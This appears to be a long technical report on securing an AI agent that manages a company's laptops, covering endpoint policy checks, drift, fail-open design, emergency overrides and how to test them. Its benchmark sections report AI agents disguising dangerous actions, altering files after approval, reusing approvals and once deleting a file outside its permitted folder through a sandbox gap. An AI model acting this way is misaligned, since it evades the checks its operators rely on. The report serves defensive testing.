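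Checking a command against fixed rules adds almost no delay. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed several such checks on an AI agent's calls, using a stand-in for the language model. The checks took 0.1 to 0.26 milliseconds on average, and 99% of runs finished within about 0.4 milliseconds. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026), a language model that judges each step an agent takes, takes about 600 milliseconds per call, more than 2,000 times as long. Even so, it took only 2.5 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time.

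*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in guards for robots. A purely rule-based guard added no measurable delay per episode, and guards that called a specially trained model once per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Guards that had language models interpret rules, reason about each action or debate one another added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

The number of calls to the model also matters. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard that examines a coding agent's system calls, the requests its tools make to the operating system. The guard used a language model for 7.8 decisions per task on average, which raised the time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. AgentSentinel, a similar guard, made 63.7 model calls per task and increased the time by 356%. Longer lists of permitted and forbidden resources would reduce the calls, but *AgentBouncer*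 warns that they could fit the known attacks too closely.

Most support tickets could tolerate any of these delays, even the 14 seconds that Koutidis and colleagues' screening took. Availability is a better reason to keep a language model out of the endpoint check. Each laptop would need enough memory and processing power to run the model, or it would have to call a remote service, and no one's VPN could restart while that service was down.

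### How the two policies drift apart

Policy drift is a growing difference between the policies on the server and those on the endpoints. Some of it is unavoidable. A laptop that is offline for six weeks misses every policy signed in that time, and Google notes in the book's chapter on resilience that users' devices may postpone updates or be unable to receive them. A staged rollout deliberately creates drift by sending a new policy to a few laptops first. The laptops may also run different versions of the executor, and an old version may not support a field in the latest policy.

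If the server permits a command that a laptop's older policy refuses, the result is a false denial, and somebody will probably complain. It is easier to miss a laptop that still permits a command the server now refuses, because a working server never sends that command. Nothing appears wrong until an intruder takes over the server.

The company can avoid both problems in normal operation by changing the two policies in the right order. It should add a permission to the laptops first and remove one from the server first. Suppose it wants to let the AI agent restart the audio service:

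1. Two administrators sign policy 38, which adds `audio` to the list of services.
2. The company sends the policy to 50 laptops, then to 500, then to the rest, and stops if problems appear.
3. Each laptop reports the policy version it holds.
4. The company adds `audio` to the server's policy. The server sends the new command only to laptops that have reported version 38, so a laptop in a drawer does not hold up the others.

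If the company later decides to withdraw the permission, it works in the other direction:

1. It removes `audio` from the server's policy and deletes any waiting commands to restart that service.
2. Two administrators sign policy 39, which leaves the service out, and the company sends it to the laptops.
3. The company keeps track of the laptops that still hold policy 38, because an intruder at the server could still restart the service on them.

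If the company updated the laptops first, the server would keep sending the command, and every laptop that policy 39 had not reached would run it. Changing the server first stops the AI agent immediately. An intruder could still use the old permission on any laptop that has not updated, even after its policy expires, because laptops still allow restarts under an expired policy. If the permission is dangerous, the company should change the server and send the new policy to every laptop at the same time.

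Replacing a permission, for example when an application's package identifier changes, combines the two procedures. The laptops accept both identifiers until the server has switched, then drop the old one. In *Design for Recovery*, another chapter of Google's book, Joyner, McCune and colleagues describe the same overlap for signing keys. Machines accept updates signed with either key until the new one has proved stable, then stop trusting the old one.

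Signed approvals can also fail because of drift, since each one names a policy version. If two people approve a wipe under policy 38 but laptop 2214 still has policy 37 because it has been switched off, the laptop will reject the wipe. The server should deliver the new policy before the command.

Refusing every lower version number makes a faulty policy slow to undo. Joyner and colleagues describe a compromise for software updates, in which each release carries a separate security version number and machines refuse anything below a minimum. The company raises that minimum only after a security fix has proved stable, so until then machines can return to the previous release. For policies, this would let the support desk reverse a mistake immediately, but an intruder with a saved copy of the old policy could also undo a correction. The company should therefore raise the minimum at once when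 a policy withdraws a dangerous permission.

To find drift, the company needs to know which policy each laptop actually holds. Google's machines continually compute a checksum for each file on their disks, and a central service compares the results with the intended contents and lists any deviations. The laptops could similarly report a digest of their policy to a system outside the management server.

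A digest shows only whether two files are identical, so if the server and the laptops store their rules in different forms, the company has to compare what the rules permit. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how a program can do this for policies written in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services. The program translates two sets of policies into logical formulas, and a solver can then prove that both sets give the same result for every request. *Cedar* (2024) suggests using such analysis to confirm that reorganising a policy has not changed anyone's permissions. The proof covers only the policies, so it would not reveal an out-of-date equipment register.

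### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon sensor, a program that protects customers' computers. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Like the executor in the example fleet, the sensor is a privileged program that takes its rules from a central service. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

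CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of detection rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 input fields although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The tests missed the mistake because they used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to read a value there. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field, and they worked.

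One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator accepted the rule before release, on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor supplied only 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed. Restarting the computer did not help, probably because the sensor's driver loads early in the boot process.

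A bounds check in the sensor, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July, along with a check that the number of inputs matches the number the rule requires. The validator could not replace these checks because it tested the rule against an incorrect description of the sensor. A management server has the same limitation. It can confirm that a policy follows the documented format, but not that every version of the executor reads the format correctly, so the laptop has to check that the fields it needs are present.

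CrowdStrike also now tests every field with a specific value and releases new rules to successively larger groups of computers. Customers can choose where and when to receive the rules.

The example company needs similar precautions because two administrators could sign a policy that crashes the executor. The executor could first load each new policy in a separate, unprivileged process and keep the old policy if that process fails. If a faulty policy stopped all 5,000 employees from working for four hours, the company would lose 20,000 hours of work. Sending it to 50 laptops first would limit the loss to 200 hours.

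The executor should also run outside the kernel. If it runs as an ordinary service and crashes, the laptop stops accepting remote commands, but the employee can usually keep working. CrowdStrike argues that security products on Windows still need a kernel driver for some functions, such as blocking malware that starts before ordinary programs, but an executor that checks only the company's own commands has no comparable need.

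### When a check cannot finish

Sometimes the laptop cannot complete a check, perhaps because a file is damaged or the disk is full. It can then refuse the command (fail closed) or run it anyway (fail open). Google's book presents this as a conflict between security and reliability. If a system's access list does not load, a design that favours security denies everyone, while one that favours reliability allows everyone. The book advises each organisation to decide first on the minimum level of security it will accept.

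An attacker may be able to cause the failure deliberately. Joyner and colleagues give the example of a central database that records which certificates the company has revoked. If the database cannot reach a separate time service, it accepts every certificate with a valid signature. An attacker could overload the network links to the time service and then use credentials the company had revoked long before. Joyner and colleagues recommend that each machine keep the last list of revoked certificates it received and use it until a newer one arrives.

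The laptops already store their policy locally, so they should not fail open when the server is unreachable. For other failures, the right response depends on the action.

| Action | Cost of failing closed | Risk of failing open | Choice for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Technicians lose information when something is already wrong | Someone reads a log that the policy protects | Closed, but keep using the last valid policy after it expires |
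| Restart a service | An employee waits for a technician | Repeated interruptions | Open if only the time of the last restart is missing; otherwise closed |
| Remove an application | The application stays for another day or two | Thousands of employees lose a program they need | Closed |
| Wipe a laptop | A thief may keep a readable disk | Permanent loss of data | Closed, with disk encryption to protect a stolen laptop |
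| Install a security update | The laptop keeps a known flaw | An intruder installs any program with system privileges | Closed if the signature is invalid; open if only the rollout schedule is missing |

If the executor locked a laptop as a precaution whenever it could not verify the approval for a wipe, an intruder at the server could lock all 5,000 laptops by sending invalid approvals, without stealing any keys.

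A policy program can also fail open in a less obvious way. *How We Built Cedar* explains that when a Cedar rule causes an error, the evaluator ignores that rule. Ignoring a permission can only make a refusal more likely, but ignoring a prohibition lets the request through if another rule permits it.

Cedar's validator can rule out such type errors in advance if every request has the fields the schema requires. An outdated executor might break that condition by leaving out a new field, much as CrowdStrike's sensor left out the 21st value. The laptop should therefore reject an incomplete request before it evaluates any rules.

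### Emergency override

If policy 38 accidentally left out `vpn-client`, the AI agent could not repair anyone's VPN. The best remedy would be a corrected policy, which two administrators could sign within minutes and which would keep both checks in force. But a bug might make the executors reject every new policy, including the corrected one. For that situation, the company needs an emergency override (a breakglass mechanism) that bypasses the normal authorisation system.

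Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the override only to the team responsible for keeping the service running. They would allow its use only from particular rooms with extra physical security on networks that normally ignore a user's location. They also recommend monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly.

In the example fleet, three senior technicians could hold override keys, and each use would require two signatures. A small program separate from the executor would verify the signatures and open a recovery account on the laptops listed in the signed statement, up to 20. The AI agent should have no access to the keys or the recovery accounts.

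Each use could expire after four hours, but the keys have to last much longer. Joyner and colleagues warn that a short-lived emergency credential may expire during the outage people need it for. A credential that lasts for months gives a thief more time to use it, so the technicians should store the hardware keys in a safe. They should also practise with the keys on a spare laptop, because people under stress may struggle with a tool they have never used.

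An override gives whoever uses it the full set of actions A on the laptops it opens. If the management server could start an override, an intruder there could bypass both checks. A permanent account that exempts senior managers from the rules would create the same risk. Joyner and colleagues describe accounts that bypass revocation as very attractive targets.

Everyday use creates a similar danger more slowly. If technicians find that an override is quicker than waiting for someone to add a new operation to the policy, they may start keeping the keys at their desks, and reviewers may stop reading the records because there are too many. Barrett and colleagues describe teams at Google that review the past week's overrides together, partly to find tasks that need a safer tool. If 25 of a month's 30 overrides reinstalled the same printer driver, the company should add that operation to the policy.

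Reviewers also need to know what happened during the override. A record that a technician opened a session at 10:15 does not show which commands they ran, and Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can evade many session-recording tools. Where possible, the recovery account should offer a few named repair operations. The company can keep unrestricted access for problems those operations cannot solve.

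### Which actions deserve a second check

The laptop should check the operation and its arguments for every command. The check takes less than a millisecond and prevents an intruder at the server from running anything outside the list. Approval from outside the server takes more work, so the company should require it only where the expected harm from a breached server exceeds that work.

The calculation below assumes a 1% chance each year that an intruder takes over the management server and uses the action on all 5,000 laptops. It also assumes that a year has 250 working days and that approval would prevent all the harm.

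| Action | Working time lost in an attack | Expected loss per year | Time spent on human approval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 83 hours, at one minute per laptop | 0.8 hours | 417 hours, for 100 restarts a day at one minute each |
| Remove one application | 833 hours, at ten minutes per laptop | 8 hours | 42 hours, for ten removals a day at one minute each |
| Wipe a laptop | 40,000 hours, at one working day per laptop | 400 hours | 20 hours, for 60 wipes at ten minutes for each of two people |

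Human approval is clearly worthwhile for wipes but wasteful for restarts. For removals, its value depends on the estimated chance of a breach. At 10% a year, the expected loss would be 83 hours, enough to justify human approval. At 1%, the automatic approval service is better because it can limit removals across the fleet without taking up anyone's time.

The harm from log collection depends on what the logs reveal, so hours of lost work are a poor measure of it. The laptop's list of three permitted logs may be enough if those logs contain only technical messages. If they also contain customers' names or passwords, the company should remove those details before collection or require approval.

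The 400 hours for wipes also depend on the laptop refusing everything outside the list. If it accepted arbitrary scripts, the company would spend 20 hours a year approving wipes and get almost no protection.

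## How to test both checks, and what such tests have found

An endpoint check might go for years without refusing anything, because a working server stops forbidden commands before they reach the laptops. If someone accidentally switched the check off on half the fleet, nobody would notice in daily use. Some of Tailscale's customers had a similar problem when Tailnet Lock skipped signature checks. To find such faults, a company has to send its laptops commands that its server would never send.

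### Why a test through the server is not enough

If an assessor asks the AI agent to remove the security software from laptop 2214 and the server refuses, the software stays and the assessor records a pass. But the command never left the server, so the result would have been the same if the laptop had no endpoint check. Even ten thousand such requests would provide evidence only about the server check.

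The two checks also work from different information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a calendar invitation and then tries to email an outside address. A guard next to the model can examine the email this agent proposes, but not one that a second agent sends by another path. A wrapper around the email tool always receives the recipient's address, but not the invitation that prompted the message. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so without more information it must either block all outside email or let this message through. The assessor therefore has to test each check in its own position, with only the information available there.

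### Setting up an isolated copy

The test copy of the fleet needs a management server, an approval service, a log collector and perhaps ten laptops, some of which can be virtual machines. It should run the same software and policy as the real one, but with its own keys and enrolment numbers. If it used the real approval keys, a leaked test approval could wipe an employee's laptop.

The copy should also have no network route to the real fleet, and the assessor should confirm this before starting. When Jing ran attacks with a sandbox switched off, two reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the change, and Jing restored the file.

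The assessor then plays an intruder who controls the management server. A small test program uses the copy's genuine server certificate to connect to a laptop and sends whatever the assessor writes, without any server check. The assessor also needs the test signing keys. A test of the expiry rule, for example, needs an approval that is genuine except for its date. If the assessor edited the date on an old approval, the laptop would reject it for its invalid signature and never apply the expiry rule.

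Each test would follow these steps:

1. Restore the laptop to a known state and put some decoy files on it.
2. Send a permitted command and confirm that it runs.
3. Send the test command, which should differ from an acceptable one in a single respect.
4. Confirm from the laptop's log that the command arrived, and find out which rule refused it.
5. Check the decoy files and the operating system's own records for any effect.
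6. Restore the laptop, switch off the rule under test and send the same command again. This time it should run.

Step 2 detects a broken executor that refuses everything. Step 4 is necessary because an undelivered command can look like a refused one. In some of Jing's early runs, the attacks never reached the AI agent, and the test program counted ordinary words in the agent's replies as refusals. Step 6 confirms that the command could have done harm and that the rule under test stopped it.

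For most wipe tests, the assessor can replace the erase function with a small program that records each call from the executor. The assessor should then run a few real wipes on virtual machines, because the replacement may behave differently from the real function.

### The tests and their expected results

In the table, laptop 2214 holds policy 37 and follows the rules set out for the example fleet.

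| What the assessor sends or changes | Expected result | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted restart of `vpn-client` | The service restarts | "Allowed", with policy version 37; a new start time for the service |
| A command to run a script, then one to remove the security software | The laptop refuses both | "Operation not listed" and "application not listed"; no new process |
| A wipe with no approval | The laptop refuses | "Approval missing"; no call to the erase function |
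| A wipe with an approval signed by an unknown key | The laptop refuses | "Signature invalid", with the key's identifier |
| A wipe command altered after approval | The laptop refuses | "Digest mismatch", with both digests |
| A genuine approval for laptop 2241 | Laptop 2214 refuses | "Wrong target", with both enrolment numbers |
| An approval that expired a minute ago, then one that starts in an hour | The laptop refuses both | "Outside validity period", with the time on the laptop's clock |
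| One approval sent twice in a row, again after a reboot, and in two simultaneous copies | The command runs once per approval | One "allowed" entry per approval; "number already used" for every other attempt |
| A power cut after the laptop saves the one-time number but before the command runs | The command does not run after the reboot | The number marked as used, with no record of completion |
| A signed copy of policy 36 | The laptop keeps policy 37 | "Version too low"; unchanged policy digest |
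| An approval that names policy 36 | The laptop refuses | "Policy version mismatch" |
| An expired policy, followed by a removal and a restart | The laptop refuses the removal and allows the restart | "Policy expired" for the removal; "allowed under expired policy" for the restart |
| A damaged file of approval keys or used numbers | The laptop refuses wipes | "Check could not finish", with the name of the file |
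| A signed cancellation by the separate route, with the management server cut off | The laptop cancels the pending wipe | "Cancelled", with the cancellation's digest |
| The log collector switched off | The laptop allows a restart but refuses a wipe | A local entry for each decision, which reaches the collector later |

A company could reasonably choose a stricter rule for the last row. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that denies every action if it cannot reach the store that holds its evidence. In the example fleet, that rule would stop VPN repairs whenever the log collector failed. The rule is more necessary for wipes, because the record has to leave the laptop before the wipe erases the laptop's own log.

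Tests of missing services should also cover services that answer late. *Connection Escrow* (2026) proposes holding an AI agent's network connection until a separate verifier gives a verdict. If no verdict arrives by a deadline, the system resets the connection. A later approval has no effect, so an attacker gains nothing by slowing down the verifier. To test this on the laptops, the assessor can hold back a genuine wipe approval and deliver it after it expires.

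*Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists the fields of a signed log entry as the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time. The laptops' entries should also include the command's digest, the policy version and the rule that decided the outcome. Without the rule, an assessor could not tell whether a laptop refused an expired approval because it had expired or for some other reason. The assessor should read the entries from the separate collector, not from the management server.

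### Similar tests of permissions for AI agents

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) reports 12 scripted tests of a gateway that carries out an AI agent's requests. Each request needs a signed permission that covers one exact action and can be used only once. In eight tests, the permission was missing, forged, altered or meant for a different request or gateway. The gateway refused all eight without using up any permission. When 32 identical requests arrived together, one succeeded and the gateway refused the other 31. It also refused a second request after the response to the first had been lost. The target itself rejected three attempts to reach it directly.

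In the remaining test, He and Yu deliberately wrote an overly permissive policy, and a harmful action went through with a valid permission. They counted each stage separately, from the policy decision to the change on the target, so their results show how far each request got. An assessor could count the stages the same way using the laptops' logs.

He and Yu also made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. The tests ran on one computer against a stand-in for a real target. He and Yu identify five moments at which a crash could leave the outcome uncertain, but did not test crashes. Their guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the component that issues permissions, so they do not cover an intruder who can sign new ones.

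In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) sent requests straight to the component that executes actions, which is closer to what the laptop tests do. None of the 10,000 direct requests without a permission succeeded, nor did any of the 10,000 sent through a different client, the 10,000 that reused a permission for a new action, or the 50,000 made under an outdated policy. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, the system denied or postponed the action every time.

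Fatmi also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, which is harder to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permission, so, read literally, the figure means that 0.07% of attempts did. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but an assessor would need to examine each of those cases before recording a pass. Fatmi works for the organisation that develops the system and tested it on one machine, with the approving component intact.

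### How much 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an assessor sends 300 forbidden commands to the laptops and every one fails. The true failure rate may still be above zero. To find an upper limit, the assessor can ask how high the rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of 300 clean results:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper limit is therefore just under 1%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives a shortcut from the same equation. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes this "rule of three" as very accurate when *n* is large.

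A check that failed 0.5% of the time would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. If one test fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the company needs to fix the bug and then pass 300 new tests, because it has now adapted the check to the original ones.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule requires independent trials and a constant probability. Sending the same expired approval 300 times does not meet these conditions. A check that applies fixed criteria gives the same answer every time, so the 300 attempts amount to one test. Repetition is more useful for testing simultaneous copies of an approval, where the outcome can depend on timing.

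The assessor could instead draw 300 different commands at random from a large collection of forbidden ones. The 1% limit would then apply to that collection. If 50 of the commands came from each of six categories, the limit for any one category would be about 6%. None of these limits applies to a new kind of command that an intruder invents and the collection lacks.

### Jing's 313 cases

Jing's benchmark tests the system introduced earlier, which has a policy gate, a separate executor and an operating-system sandbox. Jing fixed the test cases before evaluating any version.

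| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 |
| Dangerous actions disguised in 15 kinds of ways | 122 |
| Changes after approval, and forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Deliberate faults, such as a missing policy or an unwritable log | 32 |

The eight versions ranged from one that ran everything directly to the full system with a sandbox. Most neighbouring versions differed in several ways, so Jing could not attribute the change in results to one mechanism. Only two pairs differed in a single mechanism, which was a second check of a file's contents just before execution in one pair and the sandbox in the other.

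The attack success rates cover 117 of the 122 disguised actions, because the other five could not run on any version. With no controls, 115 of the 117 succeeded (98.3%). The table gives the results for four versions with controls.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Post-approval attacks blocked | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the command's text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 | 0 of 54 |
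| Full design, without the file check or sandbox | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| With the file check | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| With the file check and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

Jing counted a request for human approval as a success for the attacker, assuming that an AI agent might approve its own request. A system with a careful human approver might therefore do better than these figures suggest.

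An AI agent can submit a harmless file, get it approved and then change it. To prevent this, the executor computes the file's digest again immediately before running it. This check raised the number of blocked attacks in the post-approval group from 19 to 28 of 31. It made no difference to the disguised attacks, which don't depend on changing an approved file. In a separate live test, two of seven variations deleted a decoy file before Jing added the check, and none ran afterwards. The digest in the example fleet's signed approvals serves the same purpose.

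Adding the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised attacks that had still succeeded, and let through none that the previous version had stopped. A disguise that gets an action past the gate, which checks it before it runs, may not help against the sandbox, which limits the files the action can reach. The sandbox did not affect the three attacks in the post-approval group that the file check had missed.

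Jing also asked three language models to judge 150 of the cases, five times each, and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. Counted the same way, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These counts include some cases where the model asked for approval, so they overstate how often the models would have acted without asking. The models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, so an assessor testing a language model as a check should repeat each case.

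### Jing's modelled and real sandbox results

The 7.7% success rate comes from a program that predicted how the sandbox would respond to each case. To test the predictions, Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox.

| Outcome in the real sandbox | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Stopped by the sandboxed tool or shell | 57 |
| Stopped because the attack needed an approval that nobody could give | 4 |
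| Refused by the AI agent itself | 5 |
| Unable to run in the test installation | 10 |
| Ran without effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |
| Ran with an effect | 5 |

Jing calculated the real success rate from the 61 attacks that the system stopped (57 plus four) and the five that took effect. The result was five of 66, or 7.6%, almost the same as the predicted 7.7%. But none of those five was among the five that the program had predicted would succeed out of the same 94. For the 66 attacks alone, the program predicted a success rate of 3.0%. The close match between the overall rates was therefore largely a coincidence, and the predictions would have been a poor guide to which weaknesses to fix.

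Three of the five attacks deleted files inside the folder where the AI agent was allowed to work. The fourth result was unreliable because of files the agent had created for itself. The fifth attack was a real escape. The agent deleted a decoy outside the permitted folder, and the system reported no error. The sandbox blocked writing outside that folder on every disk volume, but blocked deletion only on the volume that contained the folder. Jing's program was written on the assumption that a sandbox that blocked a write would also block a deletion.

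Jing then ran the attacks with the sandbox on and off. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs, the attack failed with the sandbox on and ran with it off, and in no pair did the reverse happen. This is better evidence of the sandbox's value than the predicted figures, because Jing changed only one setting and tested real attacks.

### False denials from mismatched boundaries

The prediction program also reported that the full system would refuse 11 of the 54 normal tasks (20.4%). Jing examined each one and found that five only read files. The program had misclassified them as writing files, but the real sandbox allows them. That left six false denials, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%.

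The gate on its own refused none of the 54 tasks. The false denials came from a mismatch between the gate's rules and the sandbox's. The gate allowed actions in the working folder and a folder for temporary files, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the current session's folder, so it could refuse a task the gate had approved.

The same could happen in the example fleet if the server allowed the removal of an application that the laptops' policy did not list. Testing only harmful commands would not reveal this, because both checks would refuse them. The assessor should also run at least a few hundred ordinary support tasks through both checks and investigate every refusal.

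### The four defects that design review missed

Jing's tests uncovered four programming defects that nobody had found by reviewing the design.

In the first, an undefined variable caused an error whenever the gate handled two kinds of typed request. The gate treated the error as a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken. Sending a permitted command before each test would reveal this kind of defect.

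The second problem affected the log, which lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns reduced the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower. If a laptop's log loses records like this, an assessor may find no trace of a command that ran.

The other two defects involved approvals. The executor at first checked the request but not the file it referred to, so an agent could replace the file after approval. An agent could also use an approval more than once. The system initially blocked 77.8% of replays, and it blocked all of them after Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Each decision looked normal in the log, so the reuse became apparent only when Jing resubmitted a used approval.

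The tests also had flaws. The system at first failed closed in 87.5% of the cases with deliberate faults. A software change then stopped one of the faults from taking effect, so the rate fell to 81.2% even though the system was no less safe. Jing corrected the test, and the rate returned to 87.5%. Before testing how the system handles a missing key file, the assessor should therefore confirm that the laptop cannot read the file.

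Jing worked alone, wrote both the attacks and the defences, and ran everything on one Windows machine. Apart from the sandbox runs and a few live tests, the results record what the system permitted, not what ran. Because Jing assumed the gate was uncompromised, the benchmark does not measure what the executor would stop after an intruder took over the gate.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, testers run the same inputs through two programs that should follow the same rules, then examine every case where the results differ. They do not have to work out the right answer for each input in advance, so a computer can generate millions of inputs.

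Cedar's developers wrote its rules twice, once as a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and once as the 15,700-line production program in Rust. According to *Cedar*, the developers proved important properties of the model, so agreement between the two versions is also evidence that the production program has those properties.

*How We Built Cedar* describes testing each part of the system for six hours every day. The tests generate policies, data and requests, then compare the answers of the production program with those of a model of it. This method, called differential testing, found ten bugs. In one, the production program accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model rejected them. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address, so a disagreement alone does not show which version is wrong.

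The developers found 11 more bugs by testing the production program against general properties. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should produce the same policy. They found another four while writing the Lean proofs.

Purely random inputs were a poor test, because most of the policies referred to things that did not exist and never reached the main rules. The developers therefore generated a description of the data first, then policies and requests to match it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

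*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs the tests missed. Three depended on malformed input the tests did not generate, three were in functions the tests did not cover, and three needed inputs the tests were very unlikely to produce or failed to produce.

For the example fleet, the company could load the same policy into the server's checker and a laptop's checker, then send both the same typed commands. It would leave out rules that only one side applies, such as the server's ticket check. Any remaining disagreement would indicate a bug or policy drift. The inputs should include malformed commands, since an intruder would send those too.

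A test that compares only "allow" and "refuse" could miss cases where both sides allow a command but interpret it differently, as might happen with the unexpected `delete_user_data` field described earlier. The test should therefore also compare the action that each program would carry out. It would still miss any mistake that both programs share, because their answers would agree.

### The missing test of a compromised management server

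No one appears to have published an experiment measuring what an independent check on the endpoints still stops after the management server in an AI-agent system is taken over. The closest is Safin and colleagues' test of a compromised approving agent, which used a small email database and no managed machines.

Some papers analyse the problem without testing it in this way. *SecureClaw* (2026) sets out which of its guarantees fail if an attacker takes over each trusted component. A compromised gateway, for example, could reveal private data and misrepresent a request to the person approving it. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) describes a design in which the program that receives a request verifies the signature and builds the applicable policy for itself. It argues that a breach of one layer leaves the others in force. An experiment with a compromised server would test that claim.

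The closest experiments outside AI come from electricity grids. Power Magazine reports a 12-day trial in April 2017 in which hackers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked two grid control systems. They defeated the conventional system within a couple of hours, but over three days they could not penetrate the other, Spire, even with complete access to one of several copies of its control server. A later version designed for substations withstood another Sandia attack in 2022, according to Johns Hopkins DSN Lab's *Spire*.

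These results support limiting what one compromised server can do, but Spire does this by running several servers. A company with a single management server could not expect the same protection from rules on its laptops.

Another project put the check nearer to the equipment. ABB (2017) describes 2016 demonstrations at Bonneville Power Administration and Ameren Illinois in which substation devices worked together to identify and block malicious commands to open circuit breakers, even when the commands were correctly formed. According to ABB, the devices did this partly by using the physics of the electrical system. A laptop can't check a wipe command against physics in this way, so it depends much more on its policy and on evidence of approval.

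A company could run the missing experiment on its isolated copy. It would give a team full control of the test management server for several days, first with the laptops' checks off and then with them on, and count how many laptops the team could wipe each time. The team should not include anyone who wrote the endpoint policy.
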